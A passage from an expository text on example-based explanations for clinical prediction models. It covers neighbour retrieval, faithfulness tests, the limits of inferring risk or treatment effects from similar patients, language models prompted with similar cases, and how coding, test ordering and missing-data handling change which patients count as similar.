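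Gradient similarity has a less obvious problem, which is easiest to see in logistic regression. There, a patient's gradient is

(p − y) × x

where p is the predicted risk, y is 1 for death and 0 for survival, and x is the patient's data. The factor p − y is negative for everyone who died and positive for everyone who survived. If the model predicts death for the query patient, the program sets y to 1 and the factor is negative. A past patient with identical data who died then scores 1, the highest possible value, and one with identical data who survived scores −1, the lowest.

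With two outcomes, gradient similarity behaves much like outcome-matched retrieval. In the example with ten neighbours, it would rank the eight survivors last. Hanawa and colleagues found that the corresponding factor was also essential to the measure's success in deep networks. A developer who chooses gradient similarity for faithfulness could unintentionally filter by outcome.

### Rebuilding a patient from library cases

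Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, take another approach, called SimplEx. It approximates the query patient's last-layer embedding h as a mixture of library embeddings:

h ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The program finds the weights that bring the mixture as close to h as possible, given that they cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose the query patient's embedding is (4, 2), and the library contains patient A at (2, 2) and patient B at (6, 2). Half of A plus half of B gives exactly (4, 2).

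Because the final layer is linear, the same weights also reproduce the model's score. If A scores −1 and B scores 2, the query patient scores 0.5, which a sigmoid function converts to a risk of 62%. The weights apply to scores, not risks, so a doctor who averaged A's 27% risk and B's 88% risk would get 57.5% instead.

A large distance between the patient and the best mixture is a useful warning that no combination of library patients accounts for this one. Crabbé and colleagues trained a network on 240,486 American men with prostate cancer to predict death from the disease. Mixtures from a library of 100 patients reproduced the network's output almost perfectly, and about five patients were enough for each mixture. A plain average of the nearest neighbours was less accurate, and adding more neighbours made it worse.

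However, more than one mixture may give the same point. If the library also contains patient C at (4, 0) and patient D at (4, 4), half of each also gives exactly (4, 2), but the doctor would see a completely different pair of patients.

The choice of library can also change the conclusion. For one British patient whom the American model misclassified, a mixture of American patients looked reassuring because the model had classified all of them correctly, but in a mixture of British patients, the model had misclassified the most important one. Users may choose any library, including patients the model never saw in training, so the method describes how the model represents a patient but does not show which patients shaped the model. It finds the weights by solving an ordinary optimisation problem for each query, without retraining the model.

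### Testing whether retrieved cases are faithful

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, a 2020 survey, found no methods for evaluating explanations by example. That same year, Hanawa and colleagues proposed three minimal tests and applied them to two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables of measurements, none of which contained patient trajectories.

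The first test ranks the training cases again after replacing the trained network with one that has random weights. If the order hardly changes, the explanation does not depend on what the model learned. The second test checks whether the nearest case has the class the model predicted for the query. The third trains a network on two large classes, made by randomly merging the original ones, and checks whether the nearest case comes from the same original class as the query. The scores are the average share of queries that passed.

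| Measure | Random weights | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw data | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Rankings based on raw data always fail the first test because they don't use the model. Passing it is weak evidence, since influence functions pass but do badly on the other two tests. Failing it doesn't always rule a method out. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that scores from models not trained on the relevant data can still be informative.

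The last layer was weak again in the third test, where it did no better than raw data at finding cases of the same original class. In a ward model, "deteriorated" is a similar merged class, covering sepsis, bleeding and much else.

The second test suits easy image tasks better than clinical risk prediction. It compares the model's prediction with the neighbour's true label, and in easy image tasks the two nearly always match. On a ward, most patients who set off an alarm do not deteriorate, so even a perfectly faithful search will often fail the test by returning one who did not. Outcome-matched retrieval always passes by construction. Later papers still use the test, including *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024). For clinical predictors, a better check would be to run the model on the neighbours and compare the results with its prediction for the query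 patient. Close neighbours in the last layer pass this check because of the limit on the difference in scores, but neighbours from raw data or another encoder may not.

The most demanding test removes the cited cases and retrains the model. *Datamodels* (2022) did this for 300 test pictures from a standard image collection. It trained many networks on random parts of the training set and, for each test picture, fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's output based on which training pictures were included. Removing the 40 training pictures with the largest weights in each formula was enough to make the network misclassify 20% of the test pictures. Achieving the same result with the best of the simpler methods, which included influence scores and nearest neighbours in an embedding, required removing more than 600 training pictures per test picture.

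The pictures with the largest weights looked similar to the test picture. Influential cases therefore tend to be similar, but a list of the most similar cases is a poor guide to which cases the prediction depends on.

Even a faithful list of cases can fail this test. If a training set contains 300 patients with nearly the same course, removing the five shown will barely change the prediction, which may depend on the 300 as a group rather than on any individual patient.

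Researchers have begun to run removal tests on health data. *Attributing Cohen's d* (2026) examines models that estimate a person's age from biological measurements, where the gap between estimated and real age may indicate disease. The researchers scored the training samples by their influence on that gap, removed the high-scoring ones and retrained the models. In one comparison, the measured difference between patients and healthy people rose from 0.36 standard deviations to as much as 1.11. Removing samples at random left it at 0.36. This is good evidence that the scores identified influential people, but the effect is an average over a group, so it does not show that a list of five past patients explains the alarm for one patient.

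### A surrogate for differential diagnosis

A developer can also explain a network by building a second, readable model that imitates it. *Evidence-based XAI of clinical decision support systems for differential diagnosis* (Miyachi, Ishii and Torigoe, 2024) does this for a network that ranks up to 1,000 diseases from a patient's symptoms and test results. The network was trained on cases from textbooks and published case reports. The second model is a nearest-neighbour model that uses the same cases and links every neighbour it shows to its source, so a physician can read it.

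The surrogate calculates distances using the symptoms rather than the network's embedding. For each patient, it makes ten rankings, the first using only the nearest case and the last using the nearest ten, and keeps the one most similar to the network's ranking. Miyachi and colleagues measured this similarity with a score that gives most weight to the top of the list and is 1 for a perfect match.

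| Model | Agreement with the network | Agreement with the correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest case only | 0.805 | 0.535 |
| Best fixed number of cases | 0.843 | 0.579 |
| Number chosen for each patient | 0.880 | 0.626 |
| The network itself | – | 0.668 |

An agreement of 0.880 shows that published cases with similar symptoms usually support a similar list of diseases. This is useful to a physician who wants to read relevant cases before accepting a suggestion. But the agreement does not show that the network relied on those cases, because both models learned from the same literature and could reach the same predictions in different ways.

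Some of the agreement also comes from choosing the number of cases according to the network's answer. Suppose the nearest case had pneumonia and the next two had heart failure. The surrogate can show one case if the network ranks pneumonia first, or all three if the network ranks heart failure first. This is a milder form of outcome matching, and it produces agreement just as well when the network is wrong. It also gives the surrogate some of what the network learned, which explains how the surrogate became more accurate.

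A stricter test would be to fix the number of cases in advance and then change one symptom at a time, as Elhadri and colleagues recommend for prototype networks. If deleting a fever moved pneumonia far down the network's list but left the surrogate's list unchanged, the cases shown would not reflect the network's use of fever.

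## What do similar patients' outcomes say about this patient?

A clinician who sees that two of five similar past patients died can infer a 40% risk of death for the current patient only if several conditions hold. The program must have chosen the past patients without regard to their outcomes, which outcome-matched retrieval does not do. Those patients must resemble the current patient in whatever affects the risk, and they must have had the same care that this patient will get. Their outcomes must also be recorded correctly. Even then, five patients are too few for a precise estimate.

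### Two deaths among five

An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true risks reasonably compatible with a count. For two deaths among five patients, it runs from about 5% to 85%. The chance of seeing two or more deaths would be less than 2.5% if the true risk were below about 5%, and so would the chance of seeing two or fewer if the true risk were above about 85%.

| Deaths among neighbours | Share who died | Exact 95% interval |
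|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 52% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| 200 of 500 | 40% | 36% to 44% |

Five survivors are less reassuring than they look, because a true risk of one in two would still be possible.

These intervals are calculated as if the neighbours were a random sample of patients with the same underlying risk as the query patient. They aren't, because the program picks the closest patients it can find, and some may be much closer than others. If the query patient is frail and the record doesn't mention it, most of the neighbours will probably be less frail. Their death rate will then underestimate the patient's risk, and adding more of them will narrow the interval around that underestimate.

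A doctor can make a death rate based on a few similar patients less erratic by combining it with the rate in the whole library. Suppose the library's rate is 16%, and the doctor gives it the weight of ten extra patients, of whom 1.6 died. Two deaths among five patients (40%) then become 3.6 among 15, or 24%. Twenty deaths among 50 (also 40%) become 21.6 among 60, or 36%, because ten extra patients change the rate less in a larger group. The weight of ten is a judgement, and the method does not correct for neighbours who are unlike the patient.

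### How many neighbours to count

As k grows, chance affects the estimated risk less, but the added patients are less similar. The ten nearest neighbours of a woman with a leak after bowel surgery might all have had bowel surgery, while the nearest 500 would include people with hip repairs. If k equalled the number of patients in the library, every new patient would get the same estimated risk.

Lee, Maslove and Dubin (2015), in *Personalized Mortality Prediction Driven by Electronic Medical Data*, measured this trade-off on 17,152 intensive-care admissions in Boston. They compared patients by the cosine similarity of their first-day data. The predicted risk of dying within 30 days of leaving hospital was the share of deaths among the most similar patients. About 15% of all the patients died.

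| Neighbours counted | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.759 | 0.783 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.779 |

Accuracy rose quickly up to about 50 neighbours and fell slowly after about 100. Predictions from even ten neighbours ranked patients better than two standard severity scores, which reached 0.658 and 0.633. A display could therefore report the death rate among 100 neighbours and show the records of only the nearest few.

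Lee and colleagues also trained a new logistic regression for each patient, using only the most similar past patients. The AUROC was 0.830 when they trained on the 6,000 most similar patients and 0.810 when they trained on all patients, which was early evidence that leaving out dissimilar patients can improve a prediction. But 6,000 was more than a third of the available patients, and far too many for anyone to inspect. The regression trained on all patients also predicted better than the best method that counted deaths among similar patients, just as the best models in the Singapore study predicted better than its ten-neighbour method. Lee and colleagues excluded patients with missing data and treated each admission as a separate patient, so a person's own earlier admission could appear among the neighbours.

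A doctor who uses the neighbours' death rate as a prognosis needs it to be calibrated as well as to rank patients correctly by risk. Calibration means that among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% die. *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration*, a 2025 continuation of this approach, considers both properties when building a model from similar patients.

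### Asthma and pneumonia

Neighbours' outcomes reflect their treatment as well as their illness. A well-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting death from pneumonia, to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts how one program learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

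Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the project's doctors also thought people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. If a hospital had used this pattern to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

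The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the team chose logistic regression for use with patients because nobody could check what else the networks had learned. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see it and change the weight. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 of the patients and found the pattern again. The model also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

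*Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) lists nearest neighbours among the methods the project compared. Such a method has no protection against the problem, because if it matches asthma patients with other asthma patients, it will find mostly survivors.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) argues that the model correctly estimated the chance of surviving with the usual hospital care, but the decision depended on the chance of surviving at home. The paper criticises Caruana and colleagues for changing the weight for asthma instead of addressing this mismatch. The criticism is fair. Setting the weight to zero makes the model ignore asthma, which is safer than treating it as protective, but the model still doesn't estimate the chance of surviving at home.

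Unlike a bare risk score, a display of similar patients can show how those patients were treated. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to send home a man with pneumonia and asthma, and the five patients most similar to him all survived. If the display also shows that four of them went straight to intensive care, the doctor can see that their survival is poor evidence for sending him home.

A high death rate among neighbours is also hard to act on. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) points out that if past patients received a mixture of treatments, it is unclear what "more aggressive" treatment would mean for a patient at high risk under current care. Some neighbours may also have died after a decision to stop active treatment, and those deaths do not show what treatment could have achieved.

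### Why similar patients cannot show which treatment works

Once a display includes treatments, a doctor may want to compare the neighbours who received a drug with those who did not, as the lung specialist using CarePre did with heparin. In this invented group of 100 neighbours, doctors gave the drug mostly to the sickest:

| | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 16 of 40 died (40%) | 5 of 10 died (50%) |
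| Less ill | 1 of 10 died (10%) | 8 of 40 died (20%) |
| All | 17 of 50 died (34%) | 13 of 50 died (26%) |

Overall, more patients died with the drug than without it, but fewer died with it in both the severely ill and less ill groups. A doctor who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the drug is harmful.

Closer matching would help if the record contained everything that influenced the choice of treatment, but it often omits things such as how ill a patient looked to the doctor. Matching on more variables can also introduce errors. Blood pressure an hour after the first dose is partly a result of the drug, so matching on it would hide some of the drug's effect. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) warns for this reason that simply adding variables to a model may not be enough. It also notes that researchers have trouble validating their corrections because nobody observes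 what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment.

A randomised trial avoids the problem because chance decides who gets the drug. A careful study of existing records can sometimes come close, but only if the researchers fix in advance who was eligible, when treatment began and which differences to adjust for. A search for similar patients involves none of these steps. The Singapore doctor who recommended insulin by pointing to one patient who had done well on it was using that patient as an illustration, and the evidence for insulin had to come from elsewhere.

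### Neighbours' event rates as an input

Developers can also feed neighbours' outcomes into a model and test whether its predictions improve. Wang and colleagues did this in October 2026 with NECA, which gives an ordinary predictor the event rates of 100 neighbours. They used two sets of 4,000 intensive-care stays and seven kinds of predictor, from logistic regression to neural networks. NECA finds neighbours by comparing 27 indicators from the first six hours, such as low blood pressure, high lactate and mechanical ventilation.

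The table gives results for the first dataset, averaged over the four time limits from 6 to 42 hours. The last two columns also average over the seven predictors. The measure is PR-AUC, which summarises what share of alarms are right and what share of events the model detects, across all alarm thresholds. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about the event rate.

| Organ problem | Event rate | Neighbours' rate alone | Predictor without neighbours | Predictor with neighbours' rates |
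|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurological | 0.245 | 0.333 | 0.461 | 0.557 |
| Kidney | 0.239 | 0.355 | 0.353 | 0.387 |
| Electrolytes and metabolism | 0.271 | 0.303 | 0.357 | 0.378 |
| Inflammation | 0.408 | 0.467 | 0.514 | 0.538 |

The neighbours' event rates alone predicted worse than the ordinary models for three of the four problems and about equally well for the fourth. Adding these rates to the models improved prediction every time. In the second dataset, the score for neurological problems rose from 0.419 to 0.520, and the scores for the other three rose by 0.013 to 0.026.

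Most of this gain may not come from the neighbours' outcomes. Four of the seven predictors received only a handful of variables chosen for each problem, while the search used all 27 indicators, so the neighbours brought in extra information about the patient's own condition. Another test in the paper suggests that this mattered. For neurological problems, giving the predictors the neighbours' average early measurements, without any outcomes, raised the score from 0.443 to 0.509. Using the neighbours' event rates instead raised it to 0.550, so about 60% of the improvement appeared without outcomes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the decisive comparison, in which the ordinary models would also receive the 27 indicators.

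The event rates may be too low because the program counts a past patient as having had no event if that patient left intensive care early or staff did not repeat the relevant test. A doctor who saw that 10% of the similar patients had kidney problems within 24 hours would not know how many of the other 90% had stayed long enough for staff to detect a problem.

Outcome rates among neighbours can look like a prognosis even when researchers do not offer them as one. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, also from October 2026, gives such rates for four emergency patients. Of one patient's 50 nearest neighbours, 40% went to intensive care and 26% died within 28 days. The researchers chose the four patients because their illnesses differed, and state that the examples illustrate only the geometry of the index, meaning which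 patients lie close together. The examples do not show that neighbours' outcomes generally match the patient's.

The same researchers tested the outcome rate among 50 neighbours as a prediction on its own, and its average AUROC was only 0.526. Their full model, which isn't given the neighbours' outcomes, scored 0.909 with real neighbours and 0.900 with random ones. The gap was larger in a second hospital's data (0.861 against 0.828), but there the researchers substituted random neighbours in a model already trained with real ones, which may have exaggerated the difference.

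### Similar patients in a language model's prompt

A language model can read the neighbours' full notes and outcomes before it makes a prediction. Anil and colleagues reported in 2026 that this improved predictions for cancer patients. For one type of brain tumour, the AUROC of their larger model rose from 0.742 to 0.813. However, they did not compare the neighbours with randomly chosen patients, and they also changed the wording of the question when they added examples.

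*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, from November 2026, repeats the experiment with these controls. It covers 14,164 records of patients across 11 types of cancer who left a Boston hospital alive, 16.1% of whom died within 90 days. The researchers gave the discharge summary to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, and asked whether the patient would survive 90 days. They used the relative probability of the answer meaning death as the risk score, and counted a score of at least 0.5 as a prediction of death. The results below come from 5,666 records set aside for testing.

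| What the model received | AUROC | Accuracy | Predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's note, original wording | 0.828 | 46.9% | 69% |
| Patient's note, same wording as with examples | 0.858 | 75.1% | 36% |
| Note and five random patients | 0.809 | 82.7% | 18% |
| Note and five similar patients | 0.818 | 82.8% | 18% |

Adding similar patients to the note made the model much more accurate, but adding random patients helped just as much, and both made the model worse at ranking patients by risk. Accuracy rose because the model had predicted far too many deaths from the note alone, and examples of either kind made it predict death less often, so it raised fewer false alarms. Predicting survival for everyone would have been 83.6% accurate. Raising the score needed to predict death, with the threshold set on separate patients, increased accuracy with the note alone to 86.5%, although the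 model then missed more of the patients who died.

The difference in AUROC between using similar and random patients as examples was 0.006 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.018), within the 0.03 margin for equivalence that was set before the model was run on the test patients. A better search method found more useful neighbours and raised the AUROC to 0.836, but using the note alone was still better. The larger Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.871 with the note alone, 0.855 with random patients and 0.848 with similar ones. When all the notes were shortened to summaries, the AUROC was almost the same without examples (0.854) as with similar patients (0.847).

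The search found patients whose outcomes helped predict the patient's own. A neighbour vote, which takes the share of deaths among the five similar patients as the risk and uses no language model, had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.52 for five random patients. The patient's own note was much more informative, and the model reached an AUROC of 0.86 from it.

The model gave that weaker information too much weight. The researchers measured how much its answers with examples depended on its original answers, given without examples, and on the number of deaths shown, with all quantities on a common scale. If the examples had made no difference, the original answer would have had a weight of 1 and the number of deaths a weight of 0. With similar patients, the weights were 0.55 and 0.43. With random patients, the number of deaths had nothing to do with the patient being assessed, but it still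 had a weight of 0.17, so here too, showing the model more deaths pushed it towards predicting death.

Swapping the outcomes among the five similar patients did not lower the AUROC, so there was no sign that the model was learning which features of the notes went with death. But this test was weak, because in 48% of cases all five similar patients had the same outcome and swapping changed nothing. In a stronger test on a separate set of patients, the researchers replaced the similar patients with random ones, keeping the number of deaths the same. The model then ranked patients slightly better than it had with the similar ones.

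The researchers conclude that the model relied less on its good reading of the note and more on a weaker signal. They could not rule out that the model did worse simply because the prompt was longer. Five extra notes lengthened it from about 2,700 tokens to 16,000, and language models use long texts less reliably, but the researchers did not test a prompt of the same length without outcomes. They also studied only one family of small models at one hospital, so stronger models might use the examples better.

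The results do not refute those of Anil and colleagues, who used other models and predicted survival over much longer periods. Similar patients' outcomes could help more when the patient's own notes are less informative. Repeating the original experiment with randomly chosen patients as a control would show whether similarity contributed to its gains.

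## What happens when the same illness is documented differently?

A search for similar patients compares records, and two people with the same illness can have very different records. Staff decide which tests to order, how often to repeat them, which diagnoses to code and how to word the notes. The calculated distance between two patients therefore depends on their care and how it was documented, as well as on their illness.

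### One illness in two sets of codes

Suppose the query patient has septic shock, a severe infection with dangerously low blood pressure. Patient A in the case library had the same illness, but the person who coded the stay entered the infection and the low blood pressure separately. Patient B had pneumonia and never went into shock. Jaccard similarity, the number of shared codes divided by the number of distinct codes, gives this result:

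| Patient | Codes | Shared with query | Distinct codes | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query patient | Septic shock, kidney injury, ventilation | – | – | – |
| A, same illness | Sepsis, hypotension, kidney injury, ventilation | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| B, different illness | Pneumonia, kidney injury, ventilation | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |

The program retrieves B first. A ranks lower partly because the coder was thorough enough to record hypotension (low blood pressure). Without that code, A would also have scored 0.50.

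Such differences are common because hospitals and clinics record codes for several purposes. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, note that a billing code may depend more on payment rules than on why the patient came. They cite research showing that payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses. The dates on codes are also unreliable guides to when an illness began. A diabetes code carries the date when a doctor made the diagnosis, so if a program aligns two patients' timelines on that date, one patient may have had the disease for years longer than the other.

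Some facts are recorded only if staff ask about them. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* found that some staff were uncomfortable asking people with HIV about their social circumstances, that staff varied in what they wrote down, and that the software lacked standard fields for this information. A past patient with no housing problem on record may therefore never have been asked about housing.

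### Test orders as a sign of illness

Informative missingness means that whether and when something was recorded carries information about the patient or the care. For example, a missing test result is related to the patient's health if a doctor skipped the test because the patient looked well, but not if a computer error lost the result. In *Time series cluster kernels to exploit informative missingness and incomplete label information*, Mikalsen, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) define gaps as informative if their pattern differs between patients with and without the disease.

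Agniel, Kohane and Weber measured how much information test orders carry, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, simply having had the test was associated with the chance of being alive three years later. They then compared the result of each test with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test. Among the 174 tests where either helped, timing predicted survival better for 118. White blood cell counts show why:

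| White cell count | When staff ordered the test | Alive after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last one | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low | At least a year after the last one | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high | At least a year after the last one | 95.3% |

Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am unless a patient is ill. Many patients tested at that hour were already in hospital, but that explained only part of the difference in survival. Patients who had cholesterol or prostate tests, which doctors often order at routine check-ups, survived more often than others. A program that compares only test values would match a patient with normal results at 4 am to patients with normal results on an ordinary afternoon.

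Agniel and colleagues examined one kind of test at a time, so their results don't show how much timing adds once a model has the whole record. Newer studies suggest it adds less. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues predicted death within 12 hours for 23,426 intensive-care patients (*Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, 2025). The AUROC was 0.76 with measurement patterns alone, 0.85 with the clinical values and 0.86 with both, and the last two figures did not differ reliably. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026), a model given only the number of measurements and the period they covered averaged 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model.

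Testing patterns matter more when the test results are unavailable. *Preserving Informative Presence* tested an early warning model that used five vital signs and age. Adding only whether staff had ordered laboratory tests, not the results, raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849. After surgery, test orders also track suspicion of infection. In *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning*, patients who developed infections had about six times the odds of having a test ordered for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, on the seventh day, compared with patients who did not.

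A model can rely heavily on test counts even if it could do nearly as well without them. Kudamala, Kuruvikkattil and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories*, used the records of 297,861 Americans to predict falls and difficulty walking. The inputs with the highest SHAP values were counts, led by the number of sodium tests. Removing all the counts lowered the AUROC only from 0.797 to 0.789. They conclude that the model mainly uses physiology.

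That is reassuring for prediction but less so for retrieval. A predictor can shift its weight from a count to a related blood result and give nearly the same prediction. A distance formula adds up differences in every feature it receives, redundant or not, so the same counts could considerably change the list of neighbours. The same would happen in a search that compares patients by their SHAP values.

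### Filling the gaps

Most distance formulas need a value for every variable, and clinical records rarely have them all. Among the 707 patients in *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), everyone had a blood pressure reading, but more than 99% had no C-reactive protein result. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine-learning studies, found that 93 of the 114 studies that reported missing data filled in the missing values. Nearly half of those 93 did so with a simple statistic calculated from the variable alone.

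How a program fills in missing test results can affect which patient it retrieves. In this invented example, the query patient's lactate was 2 in the first hour and 6 in the fourth, with no test in between. The library contains patients D (2, 2, 3, 6), E (2, 4, 5, 6) and F (2, 1, 1, 5). The last three columns give Manhattan distances, the sums of the absolute hourly differences.

| Method | Query patient after filling | D | E | F |
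|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the last value forward | 2, 2, 2, 6 | **1** | 5 | 3 |
| Draw a straight line | 2, 3.3, 4.7, 6 | 3 | **1** | 7 |
| Assume a normal value of 1 | 2, 1, 1, 6 | 3 | 7 | **1** |
| Compare only hours 1 and 4 | 2, –, –, 6 | **0** | **0** | 1 |

Each way of filling the gap produces a different nearest neighbour. Depending on the method, the doctor would see a patient with a sudden late rise, a steady rise, or a brief recovery followed by a relapse, but nobody knows which of these the query patient had.

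Carrying the last value forward makes a patient look stable until the next measurement, which favours stable neighbours. Drawing a straight line between two measurements misses any peak or sudden drop between them, and it cannot fill a gap at the end of the record because there is no later value. Assuming normal values works if staff skip tests mainly when they see no reason for concern. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, filling gaps with normal values gave better predictions than filling them with averages or with estimates from other variables. The assumption fails when staff were too busy to test a sick patient, who would then be matched with healthy ones.

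Shen (2026), in *When Imputation Changes the Nearest Neighbor*, used traffic sensor data to measure how often filling gaps in a series changes its nearest neighbour. Filling gaps with straight lines changed the nearest neighbour found with the true series in 15% to 33% of searches, and filling them with historical averages did so in up to 44%. No study appears to have measured this in patient records. The proportion could well be higher there, because a gap in a clinical record often reflects somebody's decision.

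Some methods fill gaps in a patient's record from the records of similar patients, which is circular if the program then uses the filled record to search for similar patients. *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes such a method for diagnosis codes, where an absent code may be an unrecorded one. The method finds the closest patient and, if that patient is close enough, copies over every code that the query patient lacks. Suppose the query patient has codes for kidney injury and ventilation, and the closest patient has those and sepsis. Their Jaccard similarity rises from 0.67 to 1 after filling, and the display would show sepsis as a shared diagnosis even though nobody had diagnosed it in the query patient.

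Leaving out patients with incomplete records avoids inventing the missing values but changes the mix of patients in the library. In a study of 10,000 people who had anaesthesia (*Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014), patients with severe, life-threatening disease had test results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. A library restricted to well-documented patients would therefore contain too many very sick ones, and their outcomes would make the query patient's prospects look worse than they are.

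More complex methods use a trained network to estimate missing values. Lübberstedt and colleagues did this for 39 laboratory tests. Creatinine was available 86% of the time, but some detailed white-cell measurements were available only about 12% of the time. Retraining their model without the estimates barely changed its accuracy on patients from the same hospital. But a display that took its timelines from the completed data should mark which values are estimates, because most of those white-cell values would be.

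A safer approach is to find the neighbours that stay the same however the gaps are filled. Shen's method takes a lower and an upper limit for each missing value and checks whether one candidate is closer than another for every combination of values within those limits. In the lactate example, limits of 1 and 8 leave all three patients as possible neighbours. But if both missing values were known to be at least 3, D would always be closer than F, so the program could exclude F. The method requires a library with no gaps and does not allow time warping, so it would need considerable changes before a hospital could use it.

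### Matching patients by how closely staff watched them

Filling in a missing value hides the fact that it was missing. Developers can preserve this information by adding a missingness indicator, a variable that records whether the value was present. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) combined these indicators with several ways of filling in missing values, because knowing that a test is absent may improve prediction. Counts of measurements serve a similar purpose.

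These additions can reverse a ranking. Suppose the query patient has a lactate of 1.8 and six lactate tests in a day. Patient G had a lactate of 1.7 and one test, while patient H had a lactate of 3.4 and six tests. If one standard deviation is 2 for both lactate and the number of tests, the distances are:

| Patient | Difference in lactate | Difference in number of tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
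| G | 0.05 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| H | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

G is nearest by lactate alone, but H is nearest once the number of tests counts.

H may be the more useful case because staff who test lactate six times in a day have usually noticed something the result does not show, such as mottled skin or confusion. For a model that warns of deterioration, patients who caused similar concern could be a better guide to risk than patients who merely had the same lactate.

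The doctor reading the display may have ordered those six tests out of worry about the patient. Matching on test counts would then retrieve other patients whose doctors were worried. Many of those patients did badly, and the doctor could take their outcomes as independent support for the original suspicion. Such matching also tends to group patients with different illnesses, which makes the cases less useful for diagnosis or deciding what to do.

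Monitoring also varies for reasons unrelated to illness. After adjusting for severity, Shi and colleagues found that staff recorded an average of 11.7 temperatures in the first 24 hours for White patients and 9.7 for Black patients. The gap in blood pressure readings was smaller, at 34.2 versus 32.8. If less frequent checks usually go with milder illness, a search that uses the number of checks to find similar patients would match Black patients with people who were less ill, and would underestimate the Black patients' risk.

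A few distance measures don't require missing values to be filled in. Allam and colleagues mention one that handles both numbers and categories. Its standard form treats any comparison with a missing value as the largest possible difference, so patients with sparse records appear far from everyone and are seldom chosen as neighbours.

Mikalsen and colleagues designed a kernel, a type of similarity function, for records with missing values. Their method clusters patients many times, each time using a random selection of patients, variables and hours. It calculates each patient's probability of belonging to each cluster from the observed values only, and patients with similar probabilities count as similar. For example, with two clusters, patients at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, while patients at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a similarity of 0.22. The final similarity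 combines the similarities from all the clusterings.

The 2019 version adds indicators, so each cluster also has a typical pattern of which variables staff record and when. Mikalsen and colleagues report that this version was effective on records of patients with hospital-acquired infections. The method has two weaknesses as an explanation. A doctor cannot trace a similarity that combines many random clusterings, and patients with almost no data look nearly identical because the program gives each of them roughly the same cluster probabilities.

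### Abbreviations, templates and copied text

Notes vary even more than codes. One doctor writes "heart attack", another "myocardial infarction" and a third "MI". A keyword search treats these as three different things. An embedding usually places them close together, but it may handle abbreviations poorly when they have several meanings, such as "MS", which can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulphate.

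Templates create the opposite problem by making different patients look alike. If a hospital's standard form fills half of every note, half the text used to calculate the embedding comes from that form, and two patients could match because their doctors used it. Copied text can also be out of date. The note for day 7 may still list pneumonia that a patient recovered from on day 3, and a search could match that patient with someone who is struggling to breathe.

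*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that networks respond to such features. The researchers trained a network on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict long hospital stays. When they used LIME to find the most influential words, the results included underscores, numbers and words such as "and" and "Your". They also deleted random words from an invented note about a woman with chest pain. Of 500 damaged versions, 86 still received a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including one that didn't mention her breathlessness or raised troponin, a sign of heart damage. The researchers did not search for similar patients, but embeddings from a network like this could place a garbled note close to a coherent one.

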